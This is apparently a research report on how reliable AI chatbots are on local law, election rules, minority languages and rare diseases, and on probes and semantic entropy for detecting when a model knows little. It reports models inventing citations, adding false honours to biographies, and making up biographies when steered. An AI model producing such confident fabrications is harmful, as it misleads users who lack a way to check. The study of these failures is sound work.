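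Written answers were weaker. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 on a measure that mostly compares an answer's factual claims with those in an expert's answer. The measure is strict, so an answer can score low and still be useful. A legal expert and two assistants judged 42% of a sample of answers useful to a practising lawyer.

The legal provisions cited in these answers were right 53% of the time on average, but GPT-5.4 got 90% right and Nemotron 49B only 23%. GPT-5.4 also graded all the answers, including its own. Human markers agreed with 91% of its verdicts on whether an answer contained a bad citation. Relative to the human marks, it graded its own answers more harshly than it graded other models' answers on average.

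The models had the most trouble with exact details, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 conciliation law listed a mediator's duties. Manrique and colleagues tested models only on Colombian law, so their figures don't show how much less reliable models are on Colombian law than on American law.

Models do not always do better on American law. *DLawBench* (2026) scores models on simulated legal consultations under Chinese and US law. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored higher on every measure in the Chinese part. The two parts may differ in difficulty, and Chinese law is not thinly documented, but the result is a reason not to assume that models are unreliable on a country's law just because it is not American.

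Models may be less accurate on court rulings than on legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked 189 answers by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and found that 66.9% of the cited precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the cited laws. Only 1.4% of the replies in the three-city study cited a court ruling, so its error rates provide almost no evidence about accuracy on local case law.

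None of these 2026 tests repeats the Los Angeles, London and Sydney questions on newer models, so they cannot show whether accuracy on the Sydney questions has caught up. They also don't give a separate error rate for city or county codes.

### Asking again, or asking another chatbot

Repeating a question is an easy check. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the more often a reply came back word for word, the less often it contained a hallucination. The rank correlation was −0.89, where −1 would mean that hallucinations became less frequent with every increase in agreement. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o alone, at −0.60.

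This figure describes a trend across levels of agreement, not how well repetition separates right answers from wrong ones. The correlation could be just as strong if many of the most repeated answers were wrong. Exact matching also counts replies with the same legal content as disagreeing if they are worded differently.

Dahl and colleagues had already used ten repeated answers to measure confidence, and found that all four models were overconfident. Llama 2 was the worst, with an expected calibration error of 0.42, followed by GPT-4 at 0.19. The error tended to be larger for lower courts. When asked to name the court, GPT-4 had an error of zero on Supreme Court cases and 0.36 on appeals cases. Adjusting the scores afterwards cut Llama 2's overall error to 0.035, but only by giving every answer a confidence of 30% or less. The adjusted scores matched the model's poor accuracy but didn't identify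 any answers a user could trust.

The more recent Medicaid test is another reason not to treat repetition as a sign of accuracy. Feng asked each of the 153 questions twice. Claude gave the same figure both times for 118 questions, and 51 of those figures were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated its figure for 142 questions, and 62 of those were wrong. Over 40% of each model's repeated figures were therefore wrong, although two attempts are a weaker check than ten and GPT-5.6 Sol ran on a setting that minimises random variation.

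Asking a different chatbot has a similar weakness, because agreement between chatbots is weak evidence that they are right. When models got a Colombian multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84% of questions, worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one. Disagreement between chatbots is still a good reason to look further.

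### Election rules in ten American states

Many chatbots now search the web, and officials publish a great deal about elections. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six chatbots for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group. They asked about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. The accuracy figures come from the 1,800 answers about ordinary matters such as registration and postal voting. The other 600 answers responded to misleading claims about elections, and the chatbots rejected about nine in ten of these claims in both languages.

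In English, 71% of the ordinary answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Most of the difference came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Outdated or false answers made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish.

The chatbot affected accuracy more than the language did. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, and its Spanish score was higher than the English scores of four of its five rivals. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% in English to 38% in Spanish.

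Accuracy also varied by state, and the causes may differ. In Ohio, the best chatbot was right 83% of the time and the worst 30%, which suggests that the information was available and some models used it badly. In Arizona, no chatbot got above 70% and the scores were closer together. Five of the six gave the old deadline of five business days for fixing a mismatched signature on a ballot, which the law had changed to five calendar days for the 2026 elections. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find, in which case switching chatbots would not have helped much.

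A lack of sources was a useful warning that an answer might be incomplete. Only about a third of answers without sources were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. This is probably because the chatbot had not searched.

How a question was framed also mattered. Utah asks postal voters to write four identifying digits on the ballot envelope, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. A user who does not know that a rule exists cannot ask about it, so a chatbot's accuracy on direct questions will make it look more helpful than it is.

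The researchers asked each question only once and chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes, so these figures are not estimates for the whole country. But they point out that elections get far more official guidance and news coverage than most local procedures, so a chatbot might do worse on something like a property tax appeal.

Other evidence shows rapid improvement. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions before the 2026 midterms. CyberScoop reports that in 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's had a factual error, and that both rates fell to zero in a 2026 follow-up. The follow-up covered only three of the original six states. It also counted only factual errors, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues also marked answers down for omissions. States United still found many answers incomplete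 or inconsistent, and reports that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

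## How much less accurate are they in minority languages and small specialist fields?

Spanish speakers got fewer complete answers about American elections than English speakers, even though Spanish is one of the best documented languages. In a language with far less text, a model can go wrong in three ways, and the user needs different advice for each.

### Three failures in a minority language

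A model may have a poor command of the language. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares four models on easy school science questions translated into five African languages. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 80.3% right in English, 27.3% in Yorùbá and 6.1% in Amharic. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so the model did little better than chance in Yorùbá. Its Amharic score is far below chance, probably because many replies did not pick an option.

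A model may also know a fact in English but fail to produce it in another language. On the Nigerian official statistics, the eight models averaged 20% accuracy in English and about 11% in Yorùbá on the same questions. They could produce nearly half of those facts in one language but not in the other, although misread questions may account for part of the loss.

Or the model may not know a local fact in any language, as with most of the Nigerian figures. Badhe and colleagues describe a similar result for public holidays, which models rank accurately for the United States but much less accurately for Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

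A tester can separate the three by asking for the same fact in both languages and adding a reading task, in which the prompt contains a text with the answer:

| Problem | Reading task in Yorùbá | Fact asked in English | Fact asked in Yorùbá | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor command of Yorùbá | Wrong | Right | Wrong | A better model, or English |
| Fact not carried over from English | Right | Right | Wrong | Asking in English |
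| Local fact unknown | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Looking it up |

One model can have all three problems at once, and then only the reading task is easy to interpret.

### Answering from a text in Icelandic

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) uses a reading task of this kind. The benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in the article. Anything that departs from the supplied text or contradicts itself counts as a hallucination, so even a true statement can count if it isn't in the article.

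To find the hallucinations, they trained a small classifier for each language. GPT-5-mini rewrote correct answers to include false but plausible details and marked the words it had changed. The classifier learned from 4,000 questions, each with a correct and a false answer, and then judged every token in the answers of five open models. This is the share of answers in which it flagged at least one token:

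| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model did worst in Icelandic. Larger models reduced errors more in Danish than in Icelandic. From the smaller Qwen3 model to the larger one, the error rate fell by about three quarters in Danish and a little over half in Icelandic. The prompt always contained the answer, so missing knowledge of Iceland cannot explain these errors.

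Some of the flagged answers may be false alarms by the classifier. It labelled about 90% of tokens correctly on German and Danish test answers, but Thoresen and Smart report no such figure for Icelandic and warn that false alarms may be more common in languages with less text. The risk also grows when a language's words split into more tokens, because each token is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of tokens at random, it would flag about 10% of ten-token answers and 18% of twenty-token answers, even if all of them were correct.

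Stray flags of that sort probably do not explain the results for the two largest models. The classifier flagged 18% of Cogito-Qwen-32B's Icelandic answers and 18% of its Icelandic tokens. These figures can match only if the classifier tended to reject whole answers rather than single tokens. Icelandic speakers would need to check whether those rejections were correct, and the study did not include such a check.

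### Finding errors in Hindi

A model that grades other models' answers needs to recognise errors in the language of those answers. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, tested this ability in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. They took English answers to factual questions and English summaries of conversations, translated them with Google Translate, and had native speakers remove bad translations. GPT-4o then added one error to each text by swapping a name, changing a relationship such as the order of two events, or inserting an unsupported statement. Fourteen models were shown the original and altered versions together and had to identify the type of error in the altered one.

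GPT-4o did best, scoring 88.6% on the English answers, 85.1% on the Arabic, 84.6% on the Turkish and 81.2% on the Hindi. On the summaries, it scored 80.2% in English and 71.6% in Hindi. It had an advantage because it had written the errors. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did worst, scoring 65.5% on the English answers and 56.7% on the Hindi ones.

Some of the gap between English and Hindi may come from unclear test items rather than weaker ability in Hindi. On the factual answers, all fourteen models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, scored between 7.0 and 8.8 points lower in Hindi. If the gap came from each model's command of Hindi, it should vary more. Agreement between the two native speakers who labelled the errors in each language also fell in the same order as the models' scores, with a kappa of 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi. Planting errors in Hindi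 and Turkish often produced bad grammar, and although the team discarded the items that annotators rejected, milder awkwardness could have remained.

The type of error mattered more than the language. In the English answers, GPT-4o identified 96.1% of swapped names but only 74.4% of unsupported statements. In Hindi, it still identified 89.6% of swapped names.

### How far the gap has closed

The scores that developers publish for current models show a much smaller gap between languages. Here are more of the scores on Anthropic's page for developers, from a translated test called Global-MMLU, as percentages of each model's English score:

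| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

For large languages, the gap on this kind of test has almost disappeared, even in the cheapest model. For Yorùbá, the size of the gap depends on the model, and people who use a free or low-cost service may well get a weaker one. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 65.8% on the Yorùbá science questions and 94.8% on the English ones, so it kept 69% of its English score on an easier test. The two tests differ too much to form a single trend, but the improvement is far larger than the differences between them could plausibly explain.

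Newer models did not always perform better. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was only marginally better than OpenAI's earlier o3 in Swahili and Yorùbá, and slightly worse in French, German and Spanish.

Multiple-choice tests make the remaining gap look smaller than it is, because a model gets about a quarter of its guesses right. If Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, it would score 78% in Yorùbá. Assuming it guesses whenever it does not know, it would know the answers to about 87% of the questions in English and 71% in Yorùbá. The Yorùbá figure is then 82% of the English one, whereas the ratio of the raw scores is 87%. The same correction lowers Claude Fable 5.2's ratio by less than a percentage point.

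The test conditions were also favourable. Anthropic ran the models at the highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering, while most people chat with a model at a lower setting. The company also advises developers to submit text in a language's native script. Many people in India type their language in Latin letters on a phone, and Badhe and colleagues report that models do consistently worse on such messages, even when they seem to have understood what the user wants. They also report that models often fail reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solve in standard English. A high score for Hindi or English may therefore not apply to everyone who writes in that language.

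These figures don't show how accurate models are in Welsh or Greenlandic, because neither language is among the 15 on Anthropic's page or the 16 in Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite*, an independent comparison that does include Yorùbá and Burmese. Anthropic says Claude is capable in many languages beyond those it lists, and suggests that developers test the ones they need. Safety testing is also limited. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

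Yorùbá does not represent other minority languages well, because it has tens of millions of speakers and developers now test it routinely, which gives them a reason to improve it. Greenlandic has far fewer speakers and is not on the lists of languages they test. The Icelandic results are a closer guide to Greenlandic, but they come from open models much weaker than Claude Fable 5.2.

An average over many languages can hide low accuracy in one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, which include Igbo and Chichewa. If the model scored 60% instead of 94% in one language, the average would drop by only 0.8 points. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

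### Does the error rate follow the amount of text?

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) provides the best evidence against a simple link between how little text a language has and how many errors models make in it. Eleven open models with at most 9 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, were given 51,133 questions in 30 languages. GPT-4 had written the questions from Wikipedia articles in each language. The models wrote long answers without seeing the articles, and a detector then compared each answer with its article and flagged the tokens that seemed false.

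The detector made mistakes, so the team corrected for them:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are false, and recall is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 800 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. About 480 of the flags are right, and they make up half of the false tokens, so the answers contain about 960 false tokens, or 9.6% of the total.

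By this measure, the team found no correlation across the 30 languages between the rate and either a language's share of a large web collection or the size of its Wikipedia. The rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.83%), which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.81%). Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, and those answers contained more false tokens in total. Smaller models had higher rates than larger ones, and so did models whose developers claimed support for more languages.

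The rate does not show that these models are more useful in Sindhi than in Hebrew. It counts false statements but not omissions, so a model that replies with one vague, correct sentence gets a perfect score. As ul Islam and colleagues point out, they did not measure how much of the relevant information an answer covers. The questions also differed between languages, since they came from each language's own Wikipedia. The team used only articles that met minimums for length and number of edits, which in a small Wikipedia may leave mainly well-known subjects.

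The Sindhi figure is also less certain than the German one. The team had human markings for only five languages, all of them well documented (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish). For the other 25, they estimated precision and recall from errors that GPT-4 had planted. The rates from the two methods agreed well in the five languages (a correlation of 0.83), but nobody has shown that they agree in Sindhi.

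An earlier study, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), found more of a pattern. It had Llama, Qwen and Aya models write biographies in 19 languages and compared the results with Wikipedia. Hallucination rates varied, especially between high-resource and low-resource languages. Writing biographies is a more uniform task than answering questions about whatever a Wikipedia covers. However, a small Wikipedia may have only a short page about a person, so true statements missing from it could look like hallucinations.

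### How translation and machine grading distort the gap

A bad translation makes the gap look larger than it is. If the translator garbles a question, even a model with perfect Hindi will get it wrong, and the mistake will count against the model. The uniform losses in *Halluverse-M3* may partly come from such translation errors.

Even a well-translated test can understate the accuracy gap, because it keeps the topics chosen by the writers of the English original. A Yorùbá version of an American exam question does not test whether a model knows how a Nigerian local council works.

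Tests written in the region avoid that problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on Global-MMLU, which is translated, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. It averaged 92.9% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The lower INCLUDE score is consistent with translated tests missing gaps in local knowledge, but the three tests differ in languages and difficulty, so the 2.7-point difference does not measure those gaps. Exam questions also tend to cover what textbooks cover, so a regional exam average would not have predicted how badly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did on the Nigerian statistics.

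Machine graders can also err in either direction. A grader that raises more false alarms in Icelandic makes models look worse in that language, and one that misses more errors in Hindi makes them look better. The correction that ul Islam and colleagues used accounts for both problems if the grader's precision and recall are estimated correctly for each language. Thoresen and Smart made no such correction, which may be one reason the two studies disagree about languages with little text. Estimating precision and recall properly requires native speakers to mark a sample of real answers, and these speakers are hardest to recruit for the languages in which the grader's accuracy is most in doubt.

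### Rare diseases

In specialist fields, a model can fail because people have written little about the subject or because the task is hard. Both are likely with rare diseases. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, on 10,892 diseases from Orphanet, a reference database. The models had to list each disease's main clinical features and the genes that cause it. Software matched the features to standard medical terms, and the researchers compared them with lists compiled by experts.

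The score for features is the number of terms on both lists divided by the total number of distinct terms across the two. If the experts list 20 features and the model lists 10, of which 3 match, the score is 3 out of 27, or 0.11. The median score was below 0.10 for all six models. GPT-4o and Claude did far better on genes, finding over 60% of those on the experts' lists.

The feature scores understate how accurate the models are. Among Orphanet diseases with any listed features, the median disease has 15, so a model that gave five correct features and no wrong ones for that disease would score only 0.33. Near matches, such as a broader term for the same symptom, also earn no credit. On a measure that credits near matches, GPT-4o and Claude had a median similarity of about 0.55, and the open models about 0.40.

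The lists were also more useful than the overlap suggests. The team gave them to LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with stored descriptions. Across about 8,000 patient records, LIRICAL ranked diseases almost as well with the models' lists as with the experts'. The models did much worse when they had to name the disease themselves.

Groza and colleagues also checked whether models did better on features that are common among patients, which websites should mention more often. They did little or no better, with a median of 0.11 for Claude and 0.09 for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence against the importance of documentation, because a feature can be common among patients without being described on many pages. Limiting the experts' list to common features also means that any correct but rarer features on the model's list count as mistakes.

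### A small research literature

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, came closer to isolating the effect of how well a topic is documented. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for short literature reviews on three mental disorders, with at least 20 academic citations each. For each disorder, one prompt asked for a general overview and the other for the evidence on digital treatments. Only the name of the disorder changed in the wording. Researchers have published a great deal on major depression, less on binge eating disorder and less still on body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with perceived flaws in their appearance.

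The team looked up all 176 citations. Combining the two reviews of each disorder gives:

| Citations | Depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 6% | 28% | 29% |
| Real, with an error | 34% | 28% | 50% |
| Real and fully correct | 60% | 43% | 21% |

The share of invented citations jumps between depression and binge eating disorder and then stays level, but the share a researcher could copy without changes falls at each step. A working link was little help in identifying invented citations. Of the 33 invented citations with a digital object identifier, the code that links to a published article, 21 led to a real article on an unrelated topic.

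The reviews of digital treatments fit the pattern less well. GPT-4o invented 46% of its citations for binge eating disorder but 24% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has even fewer trials. The first review had only 24 citations and the second 17, so the difference could be chance. Each figure also comes from a single text by a model that is now old, and an early error in a text could affect many later citations.

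The same prompt was also harder to answer for some disorders than for others. More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen have tested them for binge eating disorder. A request for 20 sources is easy to meet for depression, but for binge eating disorder there are too few trials, so a model has to cite other kinds of work or make something up. A fairer test would ask the model for as many sources as it can name and tell it that it may stop early.

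### Thin documentation or a hard task?

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on one common disease and one rare one. The models diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, well but did substantially worse on a rare disease that affects several organs. The study attributes the difference both to the training data and to the difficulty of combining the symptoms. With only one disease of each kind, the results can't show how much each factor contributes.

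Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative. The psychiatric reviews and the questions about European and Saudi data-protection law each kept the task nearly the same and changed the subject, and accuracy was lower on the less documented one. This is good evidence that documentation matters for exact details such as citations and article numbers. Groza and colleagues kept the diseases the same and asked about both their genes and their symptoms. The large difference in accuracy suggests that the form of the question matters too, since one gene name is easier to recall and to mark than a list of 15 symptoms.

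Another approach is to supply the missing information and see whether the errors disappear. Badhe and colleagues cite the MIMIC-RD study, in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant symptoms. In the Chinese study, models still had weaknesses in weighing the evidence when they had the complete case. Both results suggest that the task itself is difficult, but thin documentation could still be a cause, because a description of the patient does not tell a model what the disease looks like. To test for this, researchers would also have to include a textbook entry for each candidate disease in the prompt. If the model then found the right disease, it had lacked the knowledge, and looking up sources should help. If it still failed, the user would need a specialist to interpret the case.

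Programming languages allow a cleaner version of the same experiment. A tester can set one problem in Python and in a little-used language, run both programs on the same inputs and count the failures without a human or machine grader. The problem is equally hard in both, although the rarer language may have more awkward rules. The tester could add that language's manual to the prompt to measure how much of the gap comes from not knowing those rules.

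## Can a model detect that it knows little about a subject?

Testers can find a model's weak subjects by checking its answers against a key, but a user asking about Guernsey contract law has no key, so a warning has to rely on something the system can measure when the question arrives. Researchers have looked for signs of unreliability in the model's internal activity, in how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, and in counts of phrases in its training text.

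### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, has 50 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The hidden state at the last token of a question draws on the whole question and is computed before the model writes any of its answer.

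A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and returns a probability. To build one, researchers gather questions with known labels, for example some about famous people and some about people who don't exist. They run each question through the model, save the hidden state at the last token, and fit a weight to every number in the list:

probability that the name is real = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)</sup>)

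The h values are the hidden state, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. A total of 0 in the inner brackets gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The calculation doesn't change the model and adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the question anyway.

A probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a hundred names to learn from can easily fit chance patterns, so researchers test it on names it was not trained on. Trying every layer and reporting the best one also inflates the score. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured this effect by randomly shuffling the labels of 84 names and then picking the best layer. The top 5% of these probes had an AUROC above a cutoff of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. A score of 0.70 in a test that small could therefore easily be due to chance.

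A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it or could put it into words.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Brzezinka tested four sizes of Bielik on Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. The question was always a version of "Who is this? Answer in one sentence."

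The probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. For the athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers to each question and had Claude Opus 4.8 mark the answers about famous names. The last two columns count the athletes, out of 42, for whom all five answers passed:

| Bielik model | Probe AUROC, famous or invented | All five correct, strict marking | All five correct, lenient marking |
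|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

The strict marking is too harsh, since it failed some answers that a length limit had cut off. But under strict or more lenient marking, the smallest model's internal activity showed which athletes were famous, even though its answers about them were mostly unreliable. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added a false honour, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, who has never won one.

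A familiarity signal would not flag that answer. Brzezinka tested whether a probe could instead separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 depending on the model and how the answers were marked, with no consistent pattern. The sample of 42 names is too small to establish or rule out a usable signal.

The same problem could arise in law. The chatbots in the three-city study got the New South Wales tenancy act wrong every time they cited it, and a familiarity signal might not have flagged the act. This is a guess based on findings about athletes, since none of these studies tested probes on legal provisions.

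Unusual spelling does not explain the signal, at least for athletes. Brzezinka also compared famous names with obscure real ones, which look equally Polish, and the probes still scored 0.998 or higher. Obscure and invented names were harder to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. A low familiarity score is therefore a stronger sign that the model does not know the name than that no such person exists. This distinction matters little for a warning, because the user should look up the name in either case.

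The Bielik models almost never gave such a warning themselves. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same instruction, refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones. It also refused every time for seven of the famous ones.

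### Sorting Polish names by popularity

Famous and invented names are the easy extremes, but most questions about a thinly documented domain fall in between, so a useful signal has to rise gradually with how much a model knows. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) collected 1,200 real names from the same four groups, sorted them into ten bands by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented names, for 1,440 in all.

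Twelve models from four families took part. Bielik was built for Polish. PLLuM consists of models trained on Polish text, two of them adapted from the foreign models Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual, with no special focus on Polish. Brzezinka trained each probe to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names, and then checked whether its score rose with page views among all the real names:

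| Family | Models | Correlation between probe score and page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

All four model families separated real names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for the largest model in each. Spelling may explain some of this, because a classifier given only the letters of each name reached 0.79. Only the Polish-adapted models also clearly distinguished more popular real names from less popular ones.

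The additional training in Polish is the likely cause of the difference. The correlation rose from 0.10 for Mistral NeMo to 0.28 for the PLLuM model made from it, and from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 to 0.36 for the PLLuM model made from that. The models in each pair have the same architecture and size. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3's correlation barely changed between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

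Asking in English did not help Gemma-4, which suggests that its difficulty was with the names rather than with questions in Polish. Even people whom many Poles look up may appear only a few times in its training text. The probe can then learn what a real Polish name looks like, but it has little evidence of which people the model knows. The detector may therefore need local data in the model's training, just as the answers do.

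Brzezinka compared the signal with accuracy on 240 of the real names, again using five answers per name. Bielik-11B's accuracy rose from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was only 16% even in the top band, and it got most of its five answers right for only seven of the real names. It never declined to answer in 1,600 attempts, 400 of which were about invented names.

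Qwen3-14B gets so few answers about Polish people and places right that an answer-level signal would have few correct ones to identify. A domain-level warning against asking it about these subjects would be correct nearly every time. Bielik-11B needs an answer-level signal, because a domain-level warning would steer users away from many correct answers about well-known people.

Gemma-4-12B did decline to answer some questions, but its refusals depended partly on the topic. It refused 52–64% of the time on real people, depending on their occupation, and 3% of the time on cities. When it answered, it was right 0% of the time in the lowest band and 25% in the highest. Its refusals also depend on familiarity to some extent. When Brzezinka artificially pushed its activity towards "familiar", it stopped refusing questions about unknown athletes and made up biographies instead.

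### Asking several times and comparing meanings

Sampling-based detectors need no access to a model's internal activity. Like the repeated legal questions that Curran and colleagues asked, they measure how much a model's answers to one question vary. A method called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that a mere change of wording doesn't count as disagreement:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

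Here p is the share of answers in each group. Five answers with the same meaning give 0. If three share a meaning and the other two each have a different one, the result is 0.95, and five different meanings give 1.61. For Bielik-11B, the average was 0.26 for famous athletes, 0.97 for invented ones and 1.29 for obscure ones.

In Brzezinka's first study, semantic entropy was worse than a probe at separating famous athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83. It did better at predicting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 for the three larger models. Comparing these scores with the probe's mixed results on errors favors semantic entropy, because its scores cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, whereas the probe's results cover only the famous ones.

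The second study gives a fairer comparison because both methods had to predict errors on the same real names. For Bielik-11B, semantic entropy scored 0.81 and the probe 0.76, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither method made the model's answers dependable. Bielik-11B was wrong on 84% of all 320 names in that test, including the invented ones. If it had answered only the questions that either method ranked as safest, its error rate would still have averaged 70% over all possible cut-offs. Semantic entropy also required five answers per question and a second model to group them.

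Grouping answers by meaning does not expose an error that a model repeats each time, as Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol did with many of the Medicaid limits in Feng's test. The semantic entropy of those answers would have been zero, indicating full consistency.

### Detectors in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

If a model performs worse in Urdu, the detector meant to catch its errors might also perform worse. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared the drop in model performance with the drop in detector performance across English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They tested two Mistral and two Llama models from 2024 and early 2025, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

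The factual questions asked for the capital, country or official language of a place, with about 2,400 to 2,500 of each kind. The team also used exam questions in science and the humanities, which were not available in Urdu. They counted any answer that did not match the reference answer as a hallucination.

The study tested three detectors. One was a probe, here a small neural network that takes as input the final layer's activity as the model begins its answer. The other two compared the model's main answer with 20 further sampled answers. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples share the main answer's wording, and semantic entropy groups them by meaning.

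The models' average accuracy on the factual questions fell by 49% to 66% when the questions were asked in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu instead of English. The probe's average AUROC fell by at most 11%, and it rose for questions about official languages asked in Urdu. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are relatively robust. They suggest that detection is easier because it only requires choosing between "right" and "wrong", while answering requires producing the right words in a language with less training data.

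The percentages are not directly comparable, however, because an AUROC starts from 0.5 and not from zero. On capitals, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 in English to 0.70 in Urdu. That is a fall of 11%, but the margin over guessing shrank from 0.29 to 0.20, a loss of 31%. The exam questions need a similar correction on the accuracy side, because guessing among four options gives 25%. The table shows how much of each margin disappears, treating a guess on the factual questions as always wrong:

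| Questions | Accuracy in English and in the other language | Margin lost | Probe AUROC in English and in the other language | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Urdu | 77%, 26% | 66% | 0.79, 0.70 | 31% |
| Capitals, Bengali | 77%, 28% | 64% | 0.79, 0.74 | 17% |
| Official languages, Urdu | 81%, 38% | 53% | 0.83, 0.86 | none |
| Science exams, Bengali | 61%, 42% | 53% | 0.80, 0.66 | 47% |
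| Humanities exams, Bengali | 66%, 42% | 59% | 0.79, 0.62 | 59% |

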